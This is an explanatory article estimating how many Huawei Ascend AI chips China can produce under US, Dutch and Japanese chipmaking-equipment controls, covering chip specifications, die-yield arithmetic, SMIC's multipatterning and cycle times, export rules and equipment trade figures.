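# How many Huawei Ascend AI chips China can make under US semiconductor-equipment controls

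## The chips, the factories and the US restrictions in brief

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips and China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. The United States restricts Chinese factories' access to chipmaking machines and memory, and no outsider has published a verified count of how many Ascend chips they can make under those restrictions. Estimates for 2025 alone range from 200,000 finished units to roughly 800,000, the research group Epoch AI's figure.

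An AI accelerator is a processor that specialises in multiplying large grids of numbers. Neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications, so a chip that does thousands of them at once is much faster than a general-purpose processor, both in training (when a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers using a large amount of data) and in inference (when the finished model answers requests). Manufacturers rate accelerators in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A teraflops (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations per second, and a petaflops (PFLOPS) is a thousand times that. The rating depends on how many bits each number takes up. A chip typically runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers (FP8) as on 16-bit ones (FP16), and faster still on 4-bit ones (FP4), but the shorter numbers are less precise. Two chips' ratings are therefore comparable only when they use the same number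 of bits.

If memory delivers the numbers too slowly, even fast arithmetic units sit idle. So two memory figures matter alongside the chip's speed: capacity, in gigabytes (GB), and bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out, in terabytes per second (TB/s).

### From wafer to finished unit

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The factory coats it with a light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine projects part of the circuit pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, lay down metal or insulator, and polish the wafer flat. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, once for each layer.

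The wavelength of light that a lithography machine uses limits how fine a line it can print in one pass. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China cannot buy them. Its factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and get finer features by multipatterning, which means printing a single layer in several passes. This takes more machine time and adds steps at which something can go wrong.

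A saw cuts the finished wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Some dies contain a defect and fail, and the share that works is the yield. Defects are spread fairly evenly across a wafer, so larger dies are more likely to contain one, and yield drops steeply as die size increases. A lithography machine can't print a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so a designer who wants more computing power than one die can provide has to put several side by side.

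Memory and compute dies are made in different factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the compute dies and exchanges data with them over thousands of very fine wires. Those wires are too dense for an ordinary circuit board, so a packaging plant mounts the compute dies and memory stacks together on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with copper wiring. LPDDR, a type of memory used in phones and laptops, is cheaper and doesn't have to be so close to the compute dies, but it moves less data per second. In its production model, Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of an HBM wafer to the finished accelerator.

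A unit is the packaged product that a customer buys. People call both the die and the unit a "chip", which can lead to errors in production estimates. Huawei's 910C contains two compute dies, so a million good dies make at most 500,000 units.

### The companies

Huawei, the telecoms and smartphone company in Shenzhen, designs the Ascend chips but relies on other firms to do much of the manufacturing. SMIC, in Shanghai, is China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) and now produces most Ascend compute dies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's processors and reportedly made many of the dies in the Ascend 910C. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only recently begun to make HBM in quantity. Nvidia, the American chip designer whose hardware and software most AI developers use, is the competitor usually compared with Ascend.

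The technology gap between SMIC and TSMC explains much about the chips. Foundries name their processes in nanometres, but the names stopped matching any real dimension long ago, so transistor density is a better guide. Epoch AI puts N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million. In his keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, repeated an earlier forecast that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

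### The Ascend line

The 910C was Huawei's main AI chip in 2025. Its package holds two compute dies, while the older 910B has one. Epoch AI lists 128 GB of memory for the 910C and 64 GB for the 910B. Xu gave a speed only for a system of 384 910Cs, up to 300 PFLOPS, which works out to about 780 TFLOPS per chip. This is an FP16 figure, since the 910C has no native FP8 mode. Halving it gives a rough estimate for the 910B.

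Huawei's design for 2026, the 950, has two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 each in the 910C. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei probably shrank the dies because of yield, since the 950 relies much more heavily on SMIC and large dies are expensive to make on a process that still produces many defects.

Huawei sells the new chip in two versions with different memory. The 950PR is for "prefill", the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's whole prompt. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched, so slow memory does little harm. The 950DT is for training and for "decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer and must reread its stored numbers at every step. Memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic here, and the 950DT has two and a half times as much bandwidth as the 950PR.

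It is unclear what type of memory the 950PR uses. Xu called it a "low-cost HBM" of Huawei's own design. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, partly because an unconfirmed photograph of the package shows the memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM. The chip's bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s also suggests that it doesn't use HBM, since that is half the 910C's figure and one of Nvidia's workstation cards matches it without HBM. CXMT was also short of HBM at the start of 2026 but had plenty of LPDDR. The memory is therefore probably not HBM, which matters for the number of chips China can make because a chip that needs no HBM avoids the tightest memory restrictions.

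The next generation is the 960. Huawei's 2025 roadmap planned a single model for the end of 2027, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists its specifications alongside those of the 950. In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two models. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 960 figures in the table below come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the last row gives Nvidia's H100 for comparison.

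| Model | Compute dies | Rated speed | Memory | Bandwidth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | one, about 665 mm² | about 390 TFLOPS (FP16) | 64 GB HBM | about 1.6 TB/s | in production by 2024 |
| 910C | two, about 665 mm² each | about 780 TFLOPS (FP16) | 128 GB HBM | 3.2 TB/s | early 2025 |
| 950PR | two, about 400 mm² each | 1,000 TFLOPS (FP8) | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 1.6 TB/s | Q1 2026 |
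| 950DT | same dies as the 950PR | 1,000 TFLOPS (FP8) | 144 GB HBM | 4.0 TB/s | Q4 2026 |
| 960DT | – | 2,000 TFLOPS (FP8) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | due Q1 2027 |
| 960PR | – | 2,000 TFLOPS (FP8) | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | due Q3 2027 |
| Nvidia H100 | one, 814 mm² | 989 TFLOPS (FP16), 1,979 TFLOPS (FP8) | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 2022 |

The 950DT also comes in a 96 GB version with the same bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 are this smaller version, which would let a given supply of HBM equip 50% more chips.

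Because the models differ so much, analysts often convert units into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's, or its FP16 speed if the chip has no FP8 mode. By this measure, a 910C counts for about 0.79 of an H100 and the newer 950 for about 0.51. The 950 scores lower because it has less silicon, with about 800 square millimetres of compute dies per unit, down from 1,330. A factory that switches from the 910C to the 950 can therefore report many more units from the same wafers without a matching rise in computing power. The 950 does, however, handle FP8 and FP4 natively, and it exchanges data with neighbouring chips two and a half times as fast.

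Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's current products by more than the table shows. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4, while Huawei's 950DT reaches 2. Rated speeds also somewhat understate Nvidia's lead, because its software is more mature and uses more of the hardware's capacity.

Huawei's answer is to connect more chips. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 accelerators into one tightly coupled system, while the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Xu announced for the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. This strategy makes production volume matter more. A full-size SuperPoD needs 16,384 working compute dies and about 1,150 terabytes of memory. Its 8,192 units equal roughly one per cent of even the highest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output.

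### What the United States restricts

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US controls, which affect this supply chain at four points.

Huawei has been on the BIS Entity List since 2019, so suppliers need a licence to send it US-controlled goods. Since 2020, foreign foundries have also needed a licence to make Huawei's designs with American tools. Separate rules have limited sales of finished AI chips to China since October 2022, and Nvidia's Blackwell processors are not directly available there, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). US controls on chipmaking equipment, along with Dutch and Japanese ones, prevent SMIC from obtaining EUV lithography and many other advanced tools. In December 2024, BIS also restricted exports of HBM to China, cutting Chinese chip designers off from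 the latest memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

The limits on finished chips leave Chinese buyers short of Nvidia hardware, so they turn to Huawei. AsiaOne attributes much of Huawei's rise as an AI supplier to this shift. The other three measures make it harder for Huawei to supply these customers.

Huawei is struggling to meet demand for its Ascend chips. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, describes "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up" at the September 2026 launch. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were in short supply. Neither account identifies the scarce component, but Epoch AI argues that in 2026 it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

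Five inputs could each be the limit:

- **Tools.** The lithography, etching and other machines that SMIC has, and can keep running, set how many advanced wafers it can process.
- **Wafers.** Ascend gets only part of that capacity, since SMIC makes other advanced chips on the same lines, including the processors for Huawei's phones.
- **Yield.** Only working dies count, and a low yield can waste most of a wafer.
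- **Memory.** Each unit needs its full complement of HBM or a substitute.
- **Packaging.** A plant has to join dies and memory on the interposer, and a failure at this stage can throw away good parts of both.

The scarcest input limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SMIC delivers a million good 950 dies in a year and Huawei can get enough HBM for 300,000 units. Huawei can then finish 300,000 of the 950DT, using 600,000 dies. The other 400,000 dies go unused unless Huawei packages them with cheaper memory to make up to 200,000 of the 950PR.

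## Production arithmetic: from silicon wafers to finished chips

That example began with an invented number of good dies. To estimate the real number, an analyst starts one stage earlier, with wafers, and follows them through the factory:

**units per year = wafers per year × gross dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per unit × packaging yield**

Gross dies are all the complete dies that fit on a wafer, working or not. Yield enters the formula twice, once for the dies and once for the assembled units. The formula leaves out memory supply, so it gives the number of units Huawei could finish if it had enough memory.

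Factories usually state capacity in wafer starts per month (wspm). Outside estimates of how many wafers SMIC runs for Huawei vary, so the examples here use a round 10,000 wspm, or 120,000 wafers a year, which the reader can scale up or down.

### Dies per wafer, and how many work

A standard approximation for the number of gross dies is

N = πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

where r is the wafer's radius, d its diameter and A the area of one die. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The second removes the dies that the round edge cuts off, and equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. For the 910C's die of about 665 mm² on a 300 mm wafer, this comes to 106 minus 26, or 80. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley count 78, according to Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. A gap of that size is unsurprising,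 since real wafers also lose some silicon to the saw and to an unusable rim.

The simplest law for die yield is

Y = e^(−A·D)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. A die of area A catches A·D defects on average. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a die, e^(−A·D) is the chance that a die catches none. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that gets 40% good dies at one size gets only 16% at twice that size.

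### The 910C and the 950 on the same wafers

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the 910C had a die yield of 40%. For a 665 mm² die, that implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At this yield, 32 of the 80 dies on a wafer work, enough for 16 units at two dies each. The 950's dies measure about 400 mm², so 143 fit on a wafer. At the same defect density, 58% of them would work, giving 82 good dies, or 41 units.

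Epoch AI uses a higher defect density to illustrate why large dies are difficult for SMIC. It assumes that 70% of the dies for Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor, are good. This implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, at which only 12% of 800 mm² dies would be good. Although the 70% is only an assumption, it provides a useful second case. The table applies both defect densities to both chips, using 10,000 wspm and Epoch AI's assumed packaging yield of 80%.

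| Chip | Defects per cm² | Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Units per wafer, before packaging losses | Finished units per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 0.14 | 40% | 32 | 16 | 1.5 million |
| 950 | 0.14 | 58% | 82 | 41 | 3.9 million |
| 910C | 0.26 | 18% | 14 | 7 | 0.7 million |
| 950 | 0.26 | 35% | 50 | 25 | 2.4 million |

The increase from 1.5 to 3.9 million units overstates the 950's advantage because the 950 is a smaller chip. The area of working silicon per wafer is a fairer comparison. At the lower defect density, it rises 54%, from about 21,300 mm² to 32,800 mm². Most of this gain comes from better yield, and a little from smaller rectangles filling more of the round wafer. At the higher defect density, the working area more than doubles. In H100-equivalents, the first two rows come to about 1.2 million and 2.0 million, though part of that difference reflects the 950's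 native FP8 mode.

Shrinking the die therefore helps most on a poor process, which fits Epoch AI's view that Huawei did it to improve yield. *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), by the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, similarly argues that a smaller die, combined with advanced packaging, would give Chinese AI chip designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

The comparison assumes that both chips' processes have the same defect density, which they probably don't. SMIC made the 910C's dies on N+2 and makes the 950's on N+3, which is newer and harder to run. If fewer than about 37% of the 950's dies work, a wafer of them has less working silicon than a wafer of 910C dies at 40% yield. That would require N+3's defect density to be about 1.8 times N+2's, which is quite possible early in a new process. N+3 would still partly offset the loss by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre.

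Small dies also shift some of the risk to the packaging plant. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations, and Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies or more dies per package, because SMIC's transistors will shrink only slightly. If attaching each die succeeded 95% of the time, an illustrative figure, a two-die package would succeed about 90% of the time and a four-die package about 81%. Larger packages also waste more good silicon and memory when they fail.

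### Limits of the simple yield law

Defects tend to cluster. A scratch or a burst of particles may ruin several neighbouring dies and leave the rest of the wafer clean, so more large dies survive than the simple law predicts. Engineers often allow for this with the formula Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α set at 2, a 70% yield for the phone processor implies a 26% yield for the 910C's die, compared with 18% under the simple law. Annual output would be about 1.0 million units instead of 0.7 million.

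The assumption about defect clustering matters much less when estimating the 950's yield from the 910C's. With the same clustering, a 40% yield on the larger 910C die implies 55% on the smaller 950 die, compared with 58% under the simple law. An estimate based on a die of similar size is therefore far more reliable than one based on a phone chip.

Other losses have little to do with die area. A misaligned layer can spoil a whole wafer, and a defect-free die may still run too slowly or too hot to sell. A weakness in the design may recur in the same place on every die. The law includes all these losses in D, so a value of D inferred from one chip doesn't transfer reliably to another.

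### Checking a claim about 20,000 wafers a month

Some published figures are too high even if every die works. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that at most 20,000 wafer starts per month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million 910-series dies. At a 40% yield, about 640,000 of those work. That is roughly 7.7 million working dies a year, or 3.1 million finished 910Cs.

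The most likely explanation is that "month" should read "year". The same authors put SMIC's entire advanced capacity at 45,000 wspm by the end of 2025 and wrote that it could make tens of millions of dies a year. At 40% yield the formula gives about 17 million, which supports that statement. The annual figure would make no sense if less than half the capacity already gave millions a month. Shilov (2025), in *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, restates the 20,000 wspm claim as several million chips a year, which the arithmetic supports if "chips" means dies.

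Shilov also says SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026, with half of SMIC's capacity on Ascend and a yield below 50%. This forecast is hard to reproduce too. Half of the 60,000 wafer starts per month that he gives for 2026 is 90,000 wafers a quarter, enough for 7.2 million dies. A 50% yield would give 3.6 million good dies, and 5 million would require a yield of about 70%.

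### The yields reported for SMIC

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes yields. The reported numbers come from anonymous sources and bank analysts, and they don't all measure the same thing.

Reuters' *US curbs bite, but Huawei aims high with 2025 AI chip plan* (2024) cites one person briefed on the results who put the 910C's yield at around 20%. Reuters defines yield as the proportion of chips that come off the line fully functional. Huawei had then only sent out samples and planned to start mass production in early 2025, so the figure is for an early stage of manufacturing.

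The figure appeared again in March 2025 in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. According to Fortune (2025), CSIS's unnamed chip-industry sources put SMIC's yield on advanced chips at about 20% and blamed a lack of equipment. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that the sources also said roughly 75% of 910Cs survive packaging. Since they gave a separate figure for packaging, their 20% probably refers to the share of dies on the wafer that work.

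The estimate of **about 40%** comes from a February 2025 Financial Times article. According to Tsai and Li's summary in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40%, the Ascend line was making a profit for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60%. TechPowerUp (2025) adds that the yield had doubled from 20% within a year. Many outlets repeated the story, but all rely on the Financial Times article. A rise from 20% to 40% would reconcile the Financial Times figure with Reuters's, but not with that of CSIS, whose sources were still giving 20% a few weeks later.

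Two banks put the yield of Huawei's Ascend chips at about 30% in 2025. TechNode reports that Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, estimated the 910C's yield at around 30%. Saleem notes in *Mizuho* that Rakesh made his claims about Ascend in a research note devoted to Nvidia. In a revenue forecast, Morgan Stanley assumed a 30% yield for the 910B, which uses the same die, and it expects the yield to rise to 70% by 2027. Neither account describes test data behind the numbers.

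The disagreement over die yield makes a large difference to estimated supply. With 10,000 wafer starts per month and 80% packaging yield, a die yield of 20% gives about 0.8 million 910Cs a year, 30% gives 1.2 million and 40% gives 1.5 million. If CSIS's packaging figure of 75% is right, each of these totals is about 6% lower.

**N+3 in 2026.** Evidence on the newer process's yield is even thinner. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes SMIC's 7 nm-class lines as producing substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's, but gives no percentage. A Korean press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki gave an expected yield of around 30% for SMIC's "5 nm" process. An analysis posted in another forum thread, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, gave 50% as the minimum N+3 yield Huawei needed to mass-produce the 950. The 30% figure is a forecast and the 50%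 figure is a target, and both reached the forums second-hand.

If yields of 30% to 50% do apply to a 400 mm² die, 10,000 wafer starts per month would produce about 2.1 million to 3.4 million 950s a year. At 30%, Huawei would get slightly less working silicon per wafer from the 950 than it did from the 910C at 40%. Teardowns can't show which yield is right, because the chips that analysts buy and cut open have already passed testing.

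Reports often compare these yields with a commercial threshold. Reuters puts it at more than 70%, while TrendForce, relaying the Financial Times, calls 60% the industry standard for similar chips. Such thresholds are about cost, because a wafer costs the same to process however many of its dies work. The wafer cost per good die is therefore twice as high at 20% yield as at 40%. When customers have few alternatives and the government wants domestic chips, a line can keep running at yields well below what a foundry elsewhere would accept.

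### Chips with some parts switched off

Some defective dies can still be sold. An AI processor contains many copies of the same computing core, and if a defect falls within one of them, chip companies routinely disable that core and sell the chip as a slower model. "Yield" can therefore mean either the share of dies that are flawless or the share that can be sold.

Shilov explains in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* that one early report about the 910B was translated in two ways. In some translations, four out of five processors were defective and therefore useless. In others, four out of five had defects, but Huawei might still sell them with some cores disabled or at lower clock speeds. Shilov doubted that the total yield was as low as 20%, because making the chip would then have been financially unreasonable.

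Under the simple yield law, if 20% of dies have no defects, another 32% have exactly one. A company that could rescue every die with one defect would have a sellable yield of 52%. Some can't be rescued because the defect hits circuits that the whole chip shares, but the sellable yield could still be well above the 20% that are defect-free.

This may bear on why Reuters' sources gave the 910B a yield of around 50% and the 910C only 20%, although the 910C consists of two 910B dies. Perhaps the 50% included dies with disabled cores. Or the 20% may have covered the whole package. If Huawei had joined dies without testing them first, both would be good 25% of the time, and a packaging yield of 75% would lower the result to 19%. This is less likely, because factories normally test dies before packaging. Neither explanation fits Reuters' definition of yield, which counts only fully functional chips.

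Rescued dies add to the unit count, but each provides less computing power than a fully working die, so an estimate that counts them at the full rated speed is too high.

### What multipatterning costs

SMIC's yields depend heavily on how it prints its finest layers. Ahmad and Wagner (2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*) took apart a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, and worked out the method from cross-sections. For the narrow silicon fins that form the transistors, they infer that SMIC first prints guide lines 128 nm apart, a spacing that a DUV machine can print. SMIC then coats the sides of each line with a thin film and removes the line itself, leaving two lines in its place. Repeating the process leaves four lines for each original, about 32 nm apart.

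This technique is called self-aligned quadruple patterning. SMIC also appears to use it for the lowest layer of metal wiring, where the wires are 32.5 nm apart, compared with about 40 nm on N+2. TSMC's N6 process has nearly the same transistor density as N+3, yet Ahmad and Wagner found that double patterning was enough for the N6 wiring layers they compared.

Each extra round of patterning adds deposition, etching and cleaning, and usually further exposures to cut the lines into usable pieces. The new pattern has to line up with the layers beneath it to within a few nanometres. A small error in the first round carries over into the next and can leave gaps of uneven width. Small risks at each step add up. If a die had a 99.9% chance of surviving each of 1,000 steps, 37% of dies would survive them all. Another 100 steps would bring that down to 33%.

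Exposing a layer more than once reduces throughput as well as yield. A lithography machine that has to expose a layer three times instead of once can process only a third as many wafers at that layer. A factory short of machines therefore starts fewer wafers and gets fewer good dies from each.

Multipatterning only partly explains SMIC's low yields. Shilov points out that TSMC's first 7 nm processes also used only DUV machines and were a commercial success. Patel and colleagues attribute the low yields to export controls, the immaturity of SMIC's process and the large size of Ascend dies. The process should mature with practice, and Huawei has already partly addressed the size problem by shrinking the die. Multipatterning will probably become more of a burden, though. Ahmad and Wagner expect the next process, N+4, to need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer, with less room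 for error at each step.

### Eight months from wafer to chip

SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, against around three months for similar processes at TSMC. The three-month figure appears to exclude packaging, because Tom's Hardware gives 90 to 100 days for a TSMC wafer and another 30 to 60 days for advanced packaging. It breaks JP Morgan's eight months into six for the wafer and two for packaging and module assembly. SMIC therefore takes about twice as long as TSMC at the wafer stage, and eight months rather than four to five overall.

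A long cycle reduces annual output only while a production line is growing. Once the line is full, as many wafers leave each month as enter. With an eight-month cycle, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. If capacity is rising steadily by 10,000 wspm a year, finished output lags behind current wafer starts by about 6,700 wspm. Multiplying year-end capacity by twelve will considerably overestimate that year's chip output.

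The delay also slows yield improvement. Engineers who change an early process step may wait months to learn whether more finished dies work, although measurements along the way give them some warning. A line that starts 10,000 wafers a month holds about 60,000 unfinished wafers, nearly twice as many as it would at TSMC's pace.

Shilov attributes the slow cycle mainly to multipatterning, but notes that TSMC's DUV-only processes never took this long. He suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better DUV machines, so wafers wait for them, or that its factory has slower tools and less automation. If the wait for DUV machines is the cause, SMIC can't start many more wafers until it gets more of them.

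## Export rules and trade records: which tools SMIC can and cannot get

SMIC would have to get any additional DUV machines mainly from ASML, the Dutch company that makes all of the world's commercial EUV machines and most of the DUV machines good enough for 7 nm-class chips. American and Japanese firms lead in tools for most other steps, such as etching, deposition and inspection. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all require export licences for some of these tools, but their lists differ, and several US rules depend on what a particular factory makes.

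### What each rule covers

No Chinese factory has received an EUV machine from ASML. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Dutch government had let ASML's licence for a first sale lapse in 2019, after a long American campaign to block the sale.

In December 2020 BIS added SMIC to the Entity List. It said it would normally refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, and would judge other applications case by case. Few tools fit that description, because most machines that can etch or coat a 7 nm wafer also work on a 28 nm one. Documents that Congress released in 2021 showed that SMIC's suppliers received 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, in about six months. A licence only permits a sale, and much of that $42 billion can't have been delivered quickly, because it is more than all of China spent on chipmaking equipment in 2021.

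In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security began basing licence requirements on the factory rather than the company. It required a licence for any US-controlled item going to a Chinese plant that makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors used in chips of this class. It set similar limits for memory plants. It also restricted "U.S. person" activities, so American engineers needed permission to install or repair tools at those plants, regardless of who made the tools.

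US export controls still did not directly cover most Dutch and Japanese machines. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. In September, the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners, DUV machines that print through a film of water to get finer lines. The Dutch rule did not cover the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which factories can also use to make 7 nm-class chips.

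The technical difference between the two groups is small. Regulators distinguish them by overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on top of another. The Dutch limit is 1.5 nm. ASML rates the NXT:2000i at about 1.4 nm and the NXT:1980i at about 1.6 nm.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a separate rule on chipmaking equipment that extended US control to scanners with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm bound for advanced Chinese factories. A foreign machine must normally contain a minimum share of American parts before US law applies, and the rule removed that minimum for these scanners. A year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of these two models.

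In December 2024, the Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added 24 types of equipment and three types of software to US export controls. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, even if no part of them passes through the country. The 2024 version covers chipmaking tools and is especially strict for certain factories that BIS names, including SMIC sites and plants linked to Huawei. Tools from Japan and the Netherlands are exempt because those governments have their own controls.

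| In force | Government | What it covers | Which buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines | all of China |
| December 2020 | US | items needed only for 10 nm or below; other US items case by case | SMIC and the subsidiaries named |
| October 2022 | US | all US-controlled items, and work by US persons | Chinese factories making advanced chips |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of tool, including etching, deposition and lithography | China and most other countries; easier terms for 42 |
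| September 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i and newer scanners, some deposition tools | all buyers outside the EU |
| November 2023 | US | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Chinese factories making advanced chips |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | all buyers outside the EU |
| December 2024 | US | 24 more types of tool, three types of software | China, with stricter terms for named factories |
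| April 2025 | Netherlands | more measuring and inspection tools | all buyers outside the EU |

Most entries in the table are licence requirements, which are weaker than bans. A Chinese factory that makes 28 nm chips for cars can still apply for an NXT:1980i and may well get it.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an "Affiliates Rule" that extended the restrictions on companies on its Entity List to any firm at least half owned by such companies. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a new subsidiary of SMIC or Huawei is generally not subject to Entity List restrictions unless BIS names it, although the rules on advanced factories still apply to any it builds.

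### Making 7 nm-class chips on DUV scanners

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

**half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA**

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. An immersion scanner uses 193 nm light and has an NA of 1.35, so its half-pitch is at least 36 nm, which means lines about 72 nm apart. Factories keep the spacing a little above that limit. An EUV machine uses 13.5 nm light and has an NA of 0.33, so it can print lines as close as about 20 nm apart.

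SMIC's N+3 process needs lines much closer together than 72 nm. Ahmad and Wagner measured gates 57 nm apart in the Kirin 9030, and wires 32.5, 38, 40 and 44 nm apart in the four lowest metal layers. A DUV scanner can print the wires in one pass only from the fifth layer up, where the spacing widens to 80 nm or more.

For the layer with wires 40 nm apart, one round of self-aligned patterning is probably enough, because the scanner prints lines 80 nm apart and the film on their sides leaves walls at half that spacing. The transistor fins and the lowest wires need a second round. The scanner then exposes the wafer at least once more to mark where the long parallel lines are to be cut into separate wires. The scanner's accuracy matters most in this step, because the wires in the lowest layer are only 21 to 24 nm wide and a cut that lands a few nanometres off can damage a neighbouring wire. To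 finish a wiring layer, the factory etches the pattern into the insulator below, fills the trenches with copper and polishes off the excess.

SMIC's N+3 process matches the density of TSMC's N6 without the EUV tools that N6 uses. But N6 is several generations old. N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. TSMC's newer N2 process is slightly denser than the one used for Rubin.

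SMIC still has some room to increase transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor, N+4, could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the level of the N5 process that TSMC introduced in 2020. They think a further step, to 163.6 million, would require moving some of the wiring to the back of the wafer. They call each change plausible on its own but expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic. By its own measure, which counts the transistors in every layer but the area of only one, it would reach 295 million per square millimetre in 2031. Stacking shortens the wires and makes a package more powerful, but every layer uses silicon, so stacking doesn't get more transistors out of a given number of wafers.

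Multipatterning also reduces throughput. ASML rates an NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers an hour, but a layer that needs three exposures lowers that to about 92. An EUV machine rated at 160 wafers an hour could print the same layer in one exposure.

Suppose an advanced wafer needs 40 immersion exposures and a scanner averages 60% of its rated speed. One scanner can then handle about 3,000 wafers a month, so a 10,000-wspm line needs three or four, or five if each wafer needs 60 exposures. Even ten scanners let through by a gap in the rules could therefore support a lot of advanced production.

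An immersion scanner costs less than an EUV machine. ASML's 2024 accounts imply average prices of roughly €75 million and €190 million respectively. Most of the extra cost of multipatterning comes from the time it takes on other tools and the dies it loses. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm production. Because customers are willing to pay such prices, cost has probably limited SMIC's output less than the shortage of tools has.

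### Where the tools got through

Chinese factories bought large amounts of equipment while the export rules were still being developed. The table compares the industry association SEMI's figures for total equipment sales in China with ASML's sales to China, taken from its annual reports. SEMI's figures include tools for foreign-owned plants in China and some tools from Chinese suppliers, so they are somewhat higher than imports by Chinese chipmakers alone.

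| Year | All equipment sales in China | ASML's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $18.7 billion | €2.3 billion |
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | €2.7 billion |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | €10.2 billion |

Chinese spending on chipmaking machines rose by three-quarters in the two years after the October 2022 controls. China imported nearly $40 billion of these machines in 2023, 14% more than in 2022, according to Chinese customs data.

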